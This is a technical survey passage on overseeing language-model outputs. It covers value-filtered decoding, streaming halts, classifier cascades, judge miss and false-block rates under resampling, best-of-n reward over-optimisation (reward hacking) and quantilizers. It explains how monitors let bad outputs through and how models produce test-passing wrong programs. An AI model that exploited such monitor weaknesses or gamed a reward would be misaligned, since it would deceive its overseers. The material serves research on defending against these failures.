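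SHIM uses a small model to predict the chance of a valid ending after each candidate token. The model was trained on 1,000 outputs that the proposer wrote without a mask. For each token in them, the training data recorded the state of the parser, the state of the lexer and whether the finished output was valid. While the proposer writes, SHIM multiplies the probability of each permitted token by the small model's prediction. It never permits a token that the mask forbids, so finished outputs remain valid even when the predictions are wrong.

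On 14 grammars for formulas about binary numbers, the average KL divergence between the conditioned distribution and the method's output fell from 0.16 with the mask to 0.04 with a simple logistic regression. The regression did better than the mask on 12 of the 14. It was also slightly faster, taking 2.5 seconds per output instead of 3.0, probably because it avoided openings that required long endings. ASAp, an older method that learns from invalid beginnings as it samples, took 16.6 seconds and had a divergence of 0.35 after the 100 samples it was allowed. When the regression was given only the candidate token, without the parser and lexer states, it did better than the mask on only half of the grammars.

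There is less evidence for harder grammars. On four SQL queries, the regression did better than the mask on three and worse on the only one that combined two tables. The method also needs enough valid outputs to learn from. At the 0.4 percent acceptance rate of the SQLite test files, 1,000 samples would contain about four valid outputs. The test measured divergence only over valid outputs that the proposer produced in 1,000 draws, so it provides little evidence about rarer ones.

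### Value-filtered decoding

There is no parser for safety. In May 2026, Einbinder and colleagues proposed a token veto that relies on a learned prediction instead. Let V be the probability that a response will turn out safe if the base proposer finishes it without interference. This is the same quantity as h, with safety in place of validity. *Value-filtered decoding* forbids every next token after which V would be below a threshold c, and keeps the others in their original proportions:

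q(v) = p(v) / Z if V(v) ≥ c, and 0 otherwise

where Z is again the total probability of the permitted tokens. By the argument that showed conditioning to be the smallest change, q has the lowest KL divergence from p of any distribution that avoids the forbidden tokens.

The filter never makes responses less safe on average. The value of V before a token is the average of its values after each possible next token, and removing the lowest values raises an average. So at every point, a filtered response is at least as likely to end safely as it would be if the base proposer finished it unfiltered. Since the filter permits only tokens with V of at least c, the chance of a safe ending never falls below c. Einbinder and colleagues call this the *safety floor*.

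If V is exactly right, the filter never reaches a dead end once it has found a permitted first token. V is an average of the possible next tokens' values, and an average can't exceed every value in it, so whenever V is at least c, at least one next token also has a value of at least c. When the response is complete, V is 1 if the response is safe and 0 if it isn't. Any threshold above zero therefore blocks the final token of every unsafe response, so every completed response is safe.

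With a perfect V, the threshold determines only how early the filter intervenes. In the bank transfer example, if a short enough note counts as safe, a threshold below 0.01 permits both openings and leaves A at 90 percent, as a mask would. A threshold between 0.01 and 0.9 removes A completely. No threshold gives A the 9 percent it would have under conditioning.

### The bound on unnecessary interventions

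An intervention is unnecessary if the response would have been safe anyway, and it may make the response less helpful or less fluent. Let s be the share of the base proposer's responses to a given prompt that are safe. Einbinder and colleagues prove that, among those safe responses,

P(V ever falls below c) ≤ c/(1 − c) × (1 − s)/s

If 90 percent of responses are safe, a threshold of 0.5 affects at most 11 percent of the safe ones, and a threshold of 0.1 affects at most 1.2 percent. For a mixture of prompts, the last factor becomes an average over the prompts that led to safe responses.

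The proof uses a ratio E, the probability of the text so far among unsafe responses divided by its probability among safe ones. E starts at 1. Among safe responses, its expected value after the next token always equals its current value, like a gambler's money in a fair game. By Ville's inequality, a gambler who starts with 1 euro and can't go into debt has at most a 1-in-k chance of ever reaching k euros. V falls below c only if E rises above (1 − c)/c × s/(1 − s), and the bound follows.

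The bound is useful because it covers the whole response, however long it is. Errors in separate checks on each token would add up. If a checker had an independent 1 in 1,000 chance of wrongly flagging each safe token, it would interrupt 63 percent of safe responses of 1,000 tokens.

In practice, the overseer has only an estimate of V, which Einbinder and colleagues train a small network to produce from the proposer's internal activations. The bound doesn't automatically hold for this estimate, so they set the threshold c using a separate set of responses already judged safe. They record the lowest estimated value in each response and choose c so that slightly less than a share α of these lowest values fall below it. If new prompts resemble the old ones, the filter then intervenes in at most a share α of safe responses on average, however poor the estimate is. But this procedure doesn't restore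 the safety floor. If the estimate is poor, the threshold has to be lower to let the safe responses through, and more unsafe ones get through too.

### Filtering or reweighting

The main alternative is to multiply each token's probability by e^(λV), where λ sets the strength of the adjustment. This reweighting is the smallest change that keeps the average V after the next token above a chosen level, whereas the filter requires every permitted token to reach that level. Reweighting can therefore let through a few very risky tokens if safer ones keep the average high enough. With a fixed λ, it also changes the probabilities when all the likely tokens are safe enough, unless they have the same V.

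Errors in V also affect the two methods differently. If the estimates are wrong by up to η, the reweighted distribution can be wrong by up to tanh(λη/2) in total variation distance, which is 0.46 for λ = 10 and η = 0.1. With the filter, an error matters only if it moves a token across the threshold c. Errors of up to 0.1 therefore have no effect if no token has a true value within 0.1 of c, but the filter can be worse than reweighting if many tokens are that close.

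Einbinder and colleagues tested the filter on three open models and three collections of prompts, many of which asked for harmful help. The following results are for one collection, HH-RLHF, where 84 percent of responses were harmless without a filter. At each step, the software drew up to 40 candidate tokens. If the filter rejected all of them, the software released the one with the highest estimated V as a fallback.

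| Limit on unnecessary interventions (α) | Harmless | Helpful | Unchanged | Responses using the fallback | Tokens per second |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 83.0% | 50.0% | 83.2% | 0.5% | 69 |
| 25% | 89.5% | 47.5% | 63.6% | 1.5% | 65 |
| 45% | 93.5% | 45.0% | 44.2% | 4.5% | 62 |
| 65% | 96.0% | 43.0% | 31.4% | 9.5% | 57 |
| 85% | 96.0% | 42.0% | 12.8% | 68.0% | 45 |

Under the strictest limit on unnecessary interventions, the filter changed about 17 percent of responses but did not measurably improve safety. The limit should have kept it from changing more than about 5 percent of safe responses, so most of the changed responses would have been unsafe without the filter, and many apparently stayed unsafe. Safety improved greatly only when the filter was also allowed to change many safe responses. At the most aggressive setting, it fell back on the best rejected token in two thirds of responses,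 so it was no longer working purely as a veto.

Helpfulness fell as safety rose, but part of this fall is intended, because the test counted refusals as unhelpful, even refusals to help with a crime. The language model that judged safety agreed with the researchers on 91 percent of a sample of 280 responses, so differences of a few points in safety scores could also come from the judge's errors.

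At the same level of safety, the filter kept responses much closer to the originals than three other methods did, including two based on exponential reweighting. The other methods changed every response. The filter traded off safety and helpfulness about as well as the others, and sometimes better.

When Einbinder and colleagues added random noise to the estimates of V, the filter stayed safer than one of the reweighting methods in 14 of 15 comparisons. But the filter was already safer without noise in all three collections, so the result is weaker evidence of robustness than it may appear. In PKU-SafeRLHF, noise lowered the filter's share of harmless responses from 93.5 percent to as little as 85 percent, while the reweighting method's share never fell below the 79.5 percent it had without noise.

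### Halting a stream

Most chatbots show their answers while they are still writing them, and an overseer can't recall text that the user has already read. This rules out CARS and Markov chains, which discard or rewrite whole drafts. A token filter can still work, because it changes only what comes next. However, it can't replace an opening that turns out to have no acceptable continuation. A simpler overseer monitors the text and halts it when the risk seems too high. This works like the single block, except that the user keeps whatever appeared before the halt.

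The overseer can reduce this problem by delaying the text slightly. At 70 tokens per second, holding back the latest 50 tokens delays the answer by 0.7 seconds. If the overseer recognises harmful content within 50 tokens of its first appearance, the user never sees any of it. Holding back an entire answer of 1,000 tokens would avoid the problem completely, but the user would have to wait 14 seconds.

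The delay needed depends on how early a classifier can recognise an unsafe response. The network that Einbinder and colleagues trained did about as well early in a response as late. On HH-RLHF, it identified 70 percent of unsafe responses using its estimates over the first quarter of the text, and 69 percent using those over the last quarter. In both cases it wrongly flagged about 3 percent of safe responses. The prompt and the first few sentences probably contain most of what the network can detect.

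Li, Sheng and colleagues (2025), in *From Judgment to Interference*, trained a streaming monitor on responses with labels marking where the harmful content is. After seeing an average of 18 percent of a response, the monitor was nearly as accurate as a classifier that reads the finished response. Its average F1 score, which combines missed cases and false alarms, was above 0.95 out of 1. For a 500-token answer, 18 percent is 90 tokens, which the user would already have read if the overseer held nothing back.

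*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes a system in which one classifier checks the user's request and another reads the answer as the model writes it. After each token, the second classifier estimates how likely the complete answer is to be harmful, and the system halts the answer if the estimate is too high. On Anthropic's production traffic, the classifiers raised the share of requests refused by 0.38 percentage points, or about one extra refusal in 260 requests. They also added 23.7 percent to the cost of running the model.

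Their successor, described in *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham et al., 2026), needs much less computing power. A light classifier screens all traffic and passes only suspicious exchanges to a more compute-intensive one. The system also uses probes that read the model's internal activations. These probes add little computation because the model has to compute the activations anyway. The system refused 0.05 percent of production traffic and used one fortieth of the computing power of a baseline that judged each answer together with the conversation around it. That baseline isn't the 2025 system, so the new overhead can't be found by dividing the earlier 23.7 percent by 40.

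A cascade can save a lot of compute. Suppose the first check adds 1 percent to the compute used for each answer and passes 5 percent of exchanges to a classifier that adds 50 percent. The average overhead is then 3.5 percent, compared with 50 percent if the classifier checked every exchange. But the classifier can't catch harmful answers that the first check misses. It also takes time to run, and in the meantime the system must either pause the answer or let the user keep reading.

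## When the judge makes mistakes

Suppose the overseer resamples until the judge accepts a draft, but the judge sometimes accepts a bad one. Let b be the share of drafts that are bad, m the miss rate and f the false-block rate. Of all drafts, a share b × m is bad and passes, and a share (1 − b) × (1 − f) is good and passes. The share of bad outputs among those released, or the *leak*, is therefore

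leak = b × m / [b × m + (1 − b) × (1 − f)]

This is the formula from Watts and Sokol's simpler model, with one judge in place of their vote.

Suppose a judge misses 5 percent of bad drafts and blocks 2 percent of good ones. If 10 percent of drafts are bad, 0.6 percent of released outputs are bad. If 90 percent of drafts are bad, 31 percent of released outputs are bad. In both cases, the judge divides the odds that an output is bad by (1 − f)/m, where f is the false-block rate and m is the miss rate. Here that is about 20, so odds of 1 to 9 become about 1 to 176, and odds of 9 to 1 become about 9 to 20.

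An overseer that blocks once and doesn't resample does much better on the second proposer. It releases a bad output only when the single draft is bad and the judge misses it, which happens 4.5 percent of the time.

| Attempts allowed | Good output | Bad output | Nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9.8% | 4.5% | 85.7% |
| 5 | 36.9% | 16.9% | 46.2% |
| 20 | 65.4% | 30.0% | 4.6% |
| No limit | 68.5% | 31.5% | 0% |

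### Why more attempts don't reduce the leak

In every row of the table, 31 percent of the released outputs are bad. The first draft and the fiftieth come from the same distribution and face the same test, so an accepted draft is equally likely to be bad whenever it arrives. Extra attempts only turn abstentions into releases, and they add bad outputs and good ones in a fixed proportion. Iyengar (2026), in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, gives the exact formula for n attempts with acceptance rate a:

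P(good output) = (1 − leak) × [1 − (1 − a)^n]

The second factor approaches 1 as n grows, so the probability of success can never exceed 1 − leak.

Whether resampling is worthwhile depends on what a bad output costs. If a good output is worth 1 euro, a bad one costs C euros and releasing nothing is free, then a release from the second proposer pays off on average only if C is below about 2.2. Because the same calculation applies at every attempt, the overseer should keep resampling for as long as drafts are cheap if C is below that threshold, and shouldn't release even the first draft if it is above.

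Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, pointed out early that resampling cannot get past this ceiling, whatever the computing budget. They consider false blocks less of a problem, because the overseer can ask again. That is right for a proof checker, which never accepts a wrong proof. But if the judge ever misses a bad draft, each false block leads to another draft that may be bad and get through. In the example, raising the false-block rate from 2 to 50 percent raises the leak from 31 to 47 percent, even with the same miss rate. If the overseer doesn't ask again after a block, the chance of releasing a bad output stays at 4.5 percent.

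False blocks can also be the more common error. *From Dead Code and Static Requirements to Working Engines* (2026) describes an audit that found 28 defects in automatic tests for coding agents. Of these, 24 made the tests fail correct work and 2 made them pass incorrect work. In all but one case, the researchers had first blamed the model.

### When requests differ in difficulty

More attempts can increase the leak. Suppose half of the requests are easy and half are hard, and that 10 percent of the drafts for easy requests are bad, compared with 90 percent for hard ones. After one attempt per request, the judge has accepted drafts for most of the easy requests but few of the hard ones, and 4.9 percent of the released outputs are bad. With unlimited attempts, every request gets an output, and 16 percent of them are bad. The leak for each kind of request hasn't changed, but hard requests now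 make up half of the releases.

Stroebl and colleagues explain their results on programming tasks with a similar model, whose figures they based on Llama 3.1 8B. In this model, 58 percent of tasks are easy, and 87 percent of the programs written for them are correct. Only 13 percent of the programs written for the remaining, hard tasks are correct. The judge accepts every correct program and a quarter of the incorrect ones, so 4 percent of accepted programs are wrong on easy tasks and 63 percent on hard ones. A second attempt is more likely to add a correct program than a wrong one, but a third is not, because nearly all the tasks that still lack an accepted program by then are hard. If accepting a wrong program does as much harm as accepting a correct one does good, the overseer should therefore stop after two attempts, even if further attempts took no resources.

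In their main experiment, the judge was the set of tests that comes with HumanEval, a collection of short programming tasks. To find out which accepted programs were correct, they ran the far more extensive tests of HumanEval+. One task, for example, was to return the positive numbers in a list. A model wrote a program that also rounded them down to whole numbers, and it passed the original tests because they contained only whole numbers.

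One study drew 200 programs per task and let an overseer release the first one that passed. If a wrong program did four times as much harm as a correct one did good, the best limit was five attempts or fewer for all four models tested. If the harm was great enough, it was best not to attempt the tasks at all.

Weaker models also had a larger leak than stronger ones. Several had such a large leak that even with unlimited attempts they could not have matched a single unchecked attempt by GPT-4o. Results were similar on MBPP, another collection of simple tasks. Stroebl and colleagues suspect that weaker models understand the tasks less well and so write fragile programs that happen to pass the tests. The leak formula alone explains at least part of the pattern. A weaker model writes more bad programs, so even if the tests catch the same share of them, a larger share of the programs they accept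 will be bad.

### Later tests with real judges

Iyengar repeated the comparison on HumanEval+, MBPP+ and CodeContests but measured the miss rate instead of the leak. The miss rate was higher for more capable models, which is compatible with the earlier result. For example, a better proposer might cut the share of bad drafts from 50 to 10 percent but make mistakes so plausible that the miss rate rises from 5 to 15 percent. With a false-block rate of 2 percent, the leak would still fall from 4.9 to 1.7 percent. But an overseer that used the old miss rate to estimate the new proposer's leak would expect only 0.6 percent.

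The extended tests can also miss errors, so these figures may understate the problem. *Scaling Agentic Verifier for Competitive Coding* (2026) reports a program that passed every test in a programming benchmark but failed on an input another model had built to expose such errors.

An obvious remedy is to ask several judges, but judges tend to make the same mistakes. On MATH-500, a set of competition problems, a third of the wrong answers fooled at least six of eight language models acting as judges. Iyengar derives the exact condition under which a majority vote of k judges makes the long-run leak worse than a single judge does:

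(miss rate of the vote) / (miss rate of one judge) > (share of good outputs the vote accepts) / (share one judge accepts)

Suppose each judge approves a good answer 90 percent of the time. One wrong answer in five is so convincing that each judge approves it 80 percent of the time, and no judge approves the other wrong answers. A single judge has a miss rate of 16 percent. A majority of many judges accepts all the good answers but also all the convincing wrong ones, so its miss rate is 20 percent. If half the answers are wrong, the leak, which is the share of accepted answers that are wrong, rises from 15 to 17 percent. The majority rule causes this increase, and if the overseer instead required 85 percent of a large number of judges to approve, the convincing wrong answers would almost always fail.

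The judges in the experiments met Iyengar's condition on MATH-500 but not on GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, so a general rule such as "ask more judges" is unreliable. Iyengar fitted the formulas to a small sample of labelled answers and used them to decide how to divide a budget between drafts and checks. The resulting plans came within 0.8 percentage points of the best one in hindsight, while every fixed rule lost at least 2.5 points in some setting.

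### Trading misses against false blocks

Developers can usually make a judge stricter, which lowers the miss rate but raises the false-block rate. How good this trade can be depends on what the judge gets to see. Suppose the judge of the shop's payments can check only the amount and the bank account against the files, and finds the following:

| What the judge sees | Share of good payments | Share of bad payments | Likelihood ratio (bad to good) |
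|---|---|---|---|
| Amount and account match | 90% | 5% | 0.06 |
| Amount matches, account is new | 8% | 35% | 4.4 |
| Amount doesn't match | 2% | 60% | 30 |

The *likelihood ratio* in the last column is the share of all bad payments that fall in a category, divided by the share of all good payments that do. To reach a given miss rate with the fewest false blocks, the overseer should block the payments with the highest ratio first. If it blocks only wrong amounts, its miss rate is 40 percent and its false-block rate is 2 percent. If it also blocks payments to new accounts, the rates are 5 and 10 percent. For a miss rate in between, such as 20 percent, it can block all wrong amounts and a random four in seven of the payments to new accounts, which gives a false-block rate of 6.6 percent.

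This result is the Neyman–Pearson lemma. *What Can Be Enforced?* (Ray, 2026) applies it to monitors that approve or block an agent's actions. For every miss rate, some likelihood-ratio test has the lowest false-block rate possible with the available information, and combining judges or adding software can't lower it further. In this example, no rule can achieve a miss rate of 5 percent with a false-block rate of only 2 percent. To achieve both rates, the overseer would need more information, which it could get by, for example, phoning the supplier about a new account. The result assumes that a block doesn't affect what the proposer does next.

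The best attainable pairs of error rates lie on a form of the *ROC curve*. According to *Test-time Verification via Optimal Transport* (2025), this curve and the proposer's coverage together determine exactly how far a sampling method falls short of the best possible result.

The same ratios also limit how far the overseer can reduce the leak under resampling. An overseer with plenty of time can wait for the most trustworthy kind of payment and reject all others, but this divides the odds of a bad payment by at most 18, the inverse of the lowest ratio in the table. If 90 percent of proposals are bad, at least a third of the releases will be bad, whatever rule the overseer applies to these findings. Stricter rules help only if the judge can identify payments that are even more likely to be good.

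Real judges can be far from ideal. Ray had 23 judges score 97 ordinary user tasks and 35 goals that an attacker might pursue, all from AgentDojo, a benchmark for agents that use tools. The chance that a judge scored a random attacker goal as riskier than a random user task ranged from 66 to 86 percent, where guessing would give 50. Ray then used some of the labelled examples to set thresholds meant to keep the share of attacker goals let through below a target. With a target of 10 percent, Gemma-2-9B let through 1 percent of the attacker goals but blocked 78 percent of the user tasks.

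With a target miss rate of 5 percent, all 23 judges ended up blocking everything. This reveals little about the judges, because the method can't guarantee a miss rate below 1/(k + 1) from k bad examples. The method set each threshold using half of the 35 bad instructions, so the lowest miss rate it could guarantee was just over 5 percent.

Gemma's low miss rate helps less when the overseer resamples. If its error rates held for the proposer whose drafts are 90 percent bad, 29 percent of released outputs would be bad, barely below the 31 percent for the judge with a 5 percent miss rate and a 2 percent false-block rate. The overseer would also need 32 drafts per release instead of 7. Without resampling, it would release a bad output 0.9 percent of the time with Gemma, compared with 4.5 percent with the other judge. Which judge is better therefore depends on whether the overseer resamples.

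Misses also add up when an agent takes many actions. If one action in ten is bad and the judge misses 5 percent of the bad ones, each action has a 0.5 percent chance of being bad and getting through. Over 100 independent actions, the chance that at least one bad action gets through is 39 percent. To keep that chance below 5 percent, the judge could miss only about 0.5 percent of bad actions.

More information doesn't help if the judge can't process it in time. *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (Ball, Gluch and colleagues, 2025) proves that, under cryptographic assumptions, no efficient filter can reliably separate harmful from harmless text for some models. The result extends to some filters that are allowed to edit the text.

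### Over-optimisation in best-of-n

As the earlier example of the flattering falsehood showed, best-of-n can make a judge's rare error common. The damage may appear only after an initial improvement. Suppose 30 percent of the assistant's answers to tax questions are correct, and the reward model scores correct answers above ordinary wrong ones. But one answer in 1,000 is wrong and written in such impressive legal language that it gets the highest score of all. The reward model is almost always right. Best-of-n releases a correct answer if at least one draft is correct and none is of the impressive kind:

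P(correct) = 0.999^n − 0.699^n

This rises from 30 percent for a single draft to 98 percent for 17 drafts, then falls to 90 percent for 100 drafts and 37 percent for 1,000. Researchers call this decline *over-optimisation* or *reward hacking*. As the overseer searches more drafts for high scores, a larger share of the high scores it finds are errors.

Resampling with a yes-or-no judge doesn't have this problem on a single request, because its leak stays constant. For best-of-n, Iyengar proves that as n grows, the success rate approaches the share of correct answers among the drafts with the highest possible score. In the example, that share is zero.

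### How much an imperfect score allows

Huang and colleagues study how well any method can do with an imperfect score. They assume that each draft has a true score and measure the judge's error by ε², the average squared difference between its scores and the true ones over the proposer's ordinary drafts. The overseer wants to match a target distribution, such as the proposer's correct answers in their original proportions. Let C be the average, over texts drawn from the target, of each text's target probability divided by its probability under the proposer. This equals 1 plus the χ² divergence. In the example of correct answers, C is 1 divided by the coverage, so it is 25 for a proposer that is right one time in 25.

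For every method that samples and scores drafts, and every C of at least 16, they prove that there are cases in which

loss in average true score ≥ ¼ × √(C × ε²)

This is the shortfall, mentioned earlier, that no number of drafts can remove. It arises because a judge with a small average error can still be badly wrong about the good drafts. If good drafts make up 1/C of the total, the judge can be wrong about all of them by √C × ε and still have an average squared error of only ε². With scores from 0 to 1 and an ε of 0.02, the bound is 0.025 if one draft in 25 is good and 0.1 if one in 400 is. Low coverage therefore makes the same judge less trustworthy, as well as raising the number of drafts needed.

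For best-of-n, Huang and colleagues prove an upper bound on the loss. For scores between 0 and 1 it is, up to a constant factor,

C × ln(1/ε) / n + √(n × ε²)

The first term falls as n grows, because the overseer is more likely to find a good draft. The second rises, because best-of-n makes any draft up to n times as likely, including those the judge gets wrong. The average squared error can therefore be up to n times as large among released drafts as among ordinary ones. The best n balances the two terms, but the loss is still proportional to ε^(2/3) in some cases, whereas the best possible method achieves a loss proportional to ε. When ε is 0.01, these losses are about 0.05 and 0.01, ignoring constants and C.

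Best-of-n does much better if no text is far more likely under the target distribution than under the base distribution. The first term then shrinks exponentially, and a well-chosen n brings the loss within a logarithmic factor of the best possible. Questions with a correct answer meet this condition, because the target raises the probability of every correct answer by the same factor.

### A pessimistic alternative

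To avoid the growing second term, Huang and colleagues separate the number of drafts from the strength of selection. Their method is a randomised veto that gives each draft the weight

weight = max(0, (score − λ) / β)

The overseer chooses β, where a larger value means weaker selection. It then uses a first batch of drafts to set λ so that the weights average 1. It rejects every draft that scores below λ, and above λ the probability of acceptance rises in proportion to the score.

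Suppose a third of the shop's notes score 0, a third 0.5 and a third 1. With β = 0.5, λ is 0 and the weights are 0, 1 and 2. The overseer accepts every note that scores 1, half of those that score 0.5 and none that score 0. Two thirds of the released notes come from the top group, whether the overseer has 100 drafts or a million. Best-of-n would release almost only top notes once n was large, which is better if the scores are right but worse if the top group contains the judge's mistakes.

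Huang and colleagues call the method pessimistic because it treats very unusual drafts as if the judge had overrated them. They prove that with the right β, the method's loss matches the lower bound up to a constant. The right β depends on C and ε, which the overseer usually doesn't know, but for any fixed β the guarantee no longer gets worse as the number of drafts grows.

The method was tested on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, with four reward models and up to 8,192 drafts per problem. The proposer was Phi-3-Mini, a small open model. The table gives the change in accuracy compared with a single draft.

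| Reward model | Parameters | Best of 8,192 | Pessimistic method |
|---|---|---|---|
| OASST | 1.4 billion | −5.6% | +0.9% |
| Gemma-RM | 2 billion | +4.1% | +5.6% |
| Llama-RM | 3 billion | +12.1% | +12.0% |
| ArmoRM | 7 billion | +13.1% | +12.4% |

With the weakest reward model, choosing the highest-scoring of 8,192 drafts was worse than taking the first one. The pessimistic method prevented the loss, but its gain of 0.9 percent was within the margin of error. With the two largest reward models, the methods differed little. The comparison favours pessimism somewhat, because Huang and colleagues chose the best β for it but kept n fixed for best-of-n. A better reward model improved the result far more than a more careful selection rule did.

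### Is best-of-n optimal after all?

In March 2026, Sriraman and Block published the result mentioned earlier, that best-of-n with a well-chosen n is essentially optimal for the win rate. This doesn't contradict Huang and colleagues, because the two papers make different assumptions.

| | Huang and colleagues | Sriraman and Block |
|---|---|---|
| Measure of success | Average true score | Win rate against a fresh draft |
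| Error of the judge | Average squared error of the scores | Share of pairs of drafts that the judge ranks wrongly |
| Distance of the target from the base distribution | χ² divergence | Target probability in excess of M times the base probability |

Call the judge's pairwise error e, and let E(M) be the distance in the last row. It is the part of the target that stays out of reach if no text may become more than M times as likely. Sriraman and Block prove that the shortfall in win rate for best-of-n is, up to a constant factor, at most

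n × e × ln(1/e) + E(n / ln(1/e))

They also prove that every method that samples and scores drafts falls short in some cases by about M × e + E(M), for the best choice of M. With a well-chosen n, best-of-n comes within a logarithmic factor of this shortfall.

The choice of measure matters because the hardest cases for best-of-n in the earlier paper involve rare drafts with very high true scores. Missing these drafts can greatly reduce the average score but hardly affects the win rate, which counts narrow and enormous wins equally.

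The new error measure also suits reward models because they usually learn from comparisons between two responses. If a developer multiplied every score by ten, best-of-n would select the same drafts and the pairwise error would stay the same, but the squared error would change. However, a low pairwise error doesn't guarantee a high average score. This is a serious drawback if a few outputs could do great harm, because a win rate counts a payment of 4,800 euros instead of 480 as one loss, the same as a clumsy greeting.

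Over-optimisation remains a problem under both sets of assumptions, because the first term of the new bound also grows with n. Sriraman and Block propose a simple remedy. The overseer draws n drafts and releases a random one from the top n/M of them. With a large n, this is the same as accepting any draft that scores in the top 1/M, so it amounts to the threshold veto discussed earlier, and extra drafts serve only to locate the threshold more precisely. The shortfall is then, up to a constant factor, at most

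E(M) + M × e + 1/n

In the tax example, an overseer with 1,600 drafts and M = 16 would pick at random from the top 100. On average, 1.6 of these are the impressive wrong answers and the rest are correct, so about 98 percent of releases are correct, and this holds for any larger number of drafts. Plain best-of-1,600 would be correct only 20 percent of the time. But the overseer still has to choose M, which is as hard as choosing n. Sriraman and Block therefore expect plain best-of-n to remain the usual method where a decline at large n isn't a concern.

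They also show that the pessimistic method of Huang and colleagues can be arbitrarily worse than this remedy when the goal is the win rate, so neither method is best for every purpose.

### Penalising unfamiliar drafts

Both remedies limit how much more likely any draft can become, but they don't examine whether the judge is likely to be wrong about a particular draft. In April 2026, Yu, Wu and Block (2026), in *From Curiosity to Caution*, proposed a penalty that does. They train a small network to predict the reward model's internal activations on typical responses. On an unfamiliar response, the network's predictions tend to be worse, which suggests that the reward model is also on unfamiliar ground. The overseer then picks the draft with the highest value of

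score − λ × prediction error

where λ now sets the strength of the penalty. They call this *caution*, as the reverse of a technique that rewards learning systems for seeking out situations they can't predict.

Yu and colleagues used Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct as the proposer and OASST as the reward model, with up to 512 drafts per problem. They trained the small network only on responses to GSM8K problems but also tested it on MATH-500 and on BIG-Bench Hard, a varied set of difficult tasks. Each cell gives the highest accuracy at any number of drafts, then the accuracy at 512 drafts.

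| Selection by | GSM8K | MATH-500 | BIG-Bench Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward model only | 79.3% → 71.5% | 11.5% → 8.5% | 17.3% → 1.7% |
| Reward model and penalty | 82.6% → 81.1% | 12.3% → 10.1% | 18.5% → 11.0% |
| Penalty only | 81.3% → 80.3% | 13.6% → 11.9% | 22.9% → 22.1% |

On GSM8K, caution removed most of the decline and raised the peak by more than three percentage points. On the other two tests, the overseer did best when it ignored the reward model and chose the most typical draft, because the reward model's scores made its choices worse and the penalty only partly offset this. Even on GSM8K, using the penalty alone came within a percentage point of combining it with the reward model's scores at 512 drafts.

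Some of the gain may come from the format of the answers. In an example Yu and colleagues discuss, the reward model gave one of its highest scores to a long, wrong solution that didn't put its final answer in the required format. They think the missing format probably made the solution look unfamiliar. This kind of penalty would work less well against mistakes that look like ordinary answers.

Accuracy depends on what the small network learns to predict. When it predicted the output of a random network instead of the reward model's activations, the best accuracy at 512 drafts was 74.9 percent, compared with 81.0 percent for caution in the same experiment. The versions that reproduced the activations most closely had slightly lower accuracy, probably because they also predicted unfamiliar responses well and so failed to flag them.

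A cautious overseer that is looking for something rare may reject it, because an exceptionally good draft can be as unfamiliar as an exceptionally misleading one. Yu and colleagues tested only whether final answers were correct, on problems where a typical response was often good enough, so their results don't show how many outstanding drafts the penalty would lead an overseer to reject.

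## How a limited overseer can guarantee safety

The R-fold bound limits the harm an overseer can do as well as what it can achieve. If a proposer writes something harmful once in a million drafts, an overseer with 100 attempts per request will release something harmful at most once in 10,000 requests. This holds even if nobody can recognise the harm, or if the judge prefers harmful drafts. The overseer needs a good judge only to make the released outputs useful.

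### Quantilizers

In 2015 Jessica Taylor, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposed a method that achieves as much as possible under a fixed limit of this kind. A *quantilizer* ranks the outputs of a trusted base distribution by score and picks one at random from the top fraction q, keeping their relative probabilities. According to MIRI's *New paper*, the base distribution might consist of actions weighted by how likely a person is to take them. With q = 1, the quantilizer imitates the base distribution. As q approaches 0, it tends towards choosing the highest-scoring output the base distribution could produce.

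For a veto-only overseer, this is the threshold veto from the comparison with best-of-64, with the threshold at the top q.

Let c(y) be the cost of any harm in the text y that the score overlooks, and assume that it is never negative. The quantilizer releases y with probability Q(y), which is p(y)/q for texts in the top fraction and 0 for all others. So Q(y) is at most p(y)/q for every text, and

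average cost = Σ Q(y)c(y) ≤ (1/q) × Σ p(y)c(y)

With q = 1%, the average hidden cost is at most 100 times that of the base distribution. If the shop assistant's ordinary stock orders have hidden costs of 10 cents on average, a 1% quantilizer's orders have hidden costs of at most 10 euros on average. The average reaches this limit only if all the hidden cost lies in the top 1% of orders.

Taylor also proved that a quantilizer gets the highest average score of any rule that guarantees average harm will rise by a factor of at most 1/q. If a rule makes some output more than 1/q times as likely as it is under p, and all the harm lies in that output, average harm rises by a factor of more than 1/q. A rule with this guarantee must therefore keep the probability of every output y at or below p(y)/q. Within these limits, the average score is highest when the best output gets its full allowance, then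 the next best, and so on until the probabilities add up to one, which is how a quantilizer assigns them.

Many other compromises between imitation and optimisation have no such guarantee. *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?* (Carey, 2019) points out that some methods always pick the action with the highest weighted sum of score and similarity to human behaviour. If that action is a letter the proposer would write once in 10^50 drafts, the method makes it 10^50 times as likely.

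### What the guarantee assumes

The bound is useful only if the base distribution is already very safe. If 1 percent of ordinary drafts are harmful, a 1 percent quantilizer could release only harmful ones. Safety is also hard to establish. To be 95 percent confident that a proposer produces at most one harmful draft in a million, the overseer would need to check about three million drafts and find none harmful, and it would have to be able to recognise harm when checking.

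The guarantee also covers only one choice at a time. Suppose 1 percent of the assistant's ordinary orders are on credit, which is harmless unless ten in a row bankrupt the shop. If orders are independent, the chance of ten in a row is 0.01^10, or one in 10^20. But a 1% quantilizer whose score favours credit will place every order on credit, so bankruptcy is certain. Each order stays within the guarantee's factor of 100, but over ten orders these factors multiply to 10^20. MIRI also reports that quantilizers do badly in repeated games.

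The overseer could avoid this by treating all ten orders as a single output, which would limit the chance of bankruptcy to one in 10^18. It would then have to judge the whole plan before placing the first order, and it would have about 100 plans to choose from instead of 100 options for each order. If the total harm were just the sum of the harms from each order, quantilizing each order separately would be fine.

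Finally, enough of the plans in the top fraction have to be useful. If only one plan in 10,000 is useful, a 1% quantilizer will release a useful one at most 1% of the time. Setting q to 0.01% solves this problem, but a harm that occurs in one in a million ordinary drafts could then occur in one in 100 released plans.

### When quantilizing is the right choice

Carey divides an action's true value into the score and a hidden part, and asks which strategy has the best guarantee. If the hidden part can be very bad but never very good, a quantilizer has the best guarantee. If it can be very good but its losses are limited, the best guarantee comes from either pure optimisation or pure imitation. If its gains and losses are both unlimited, only imitation has any guarantee.

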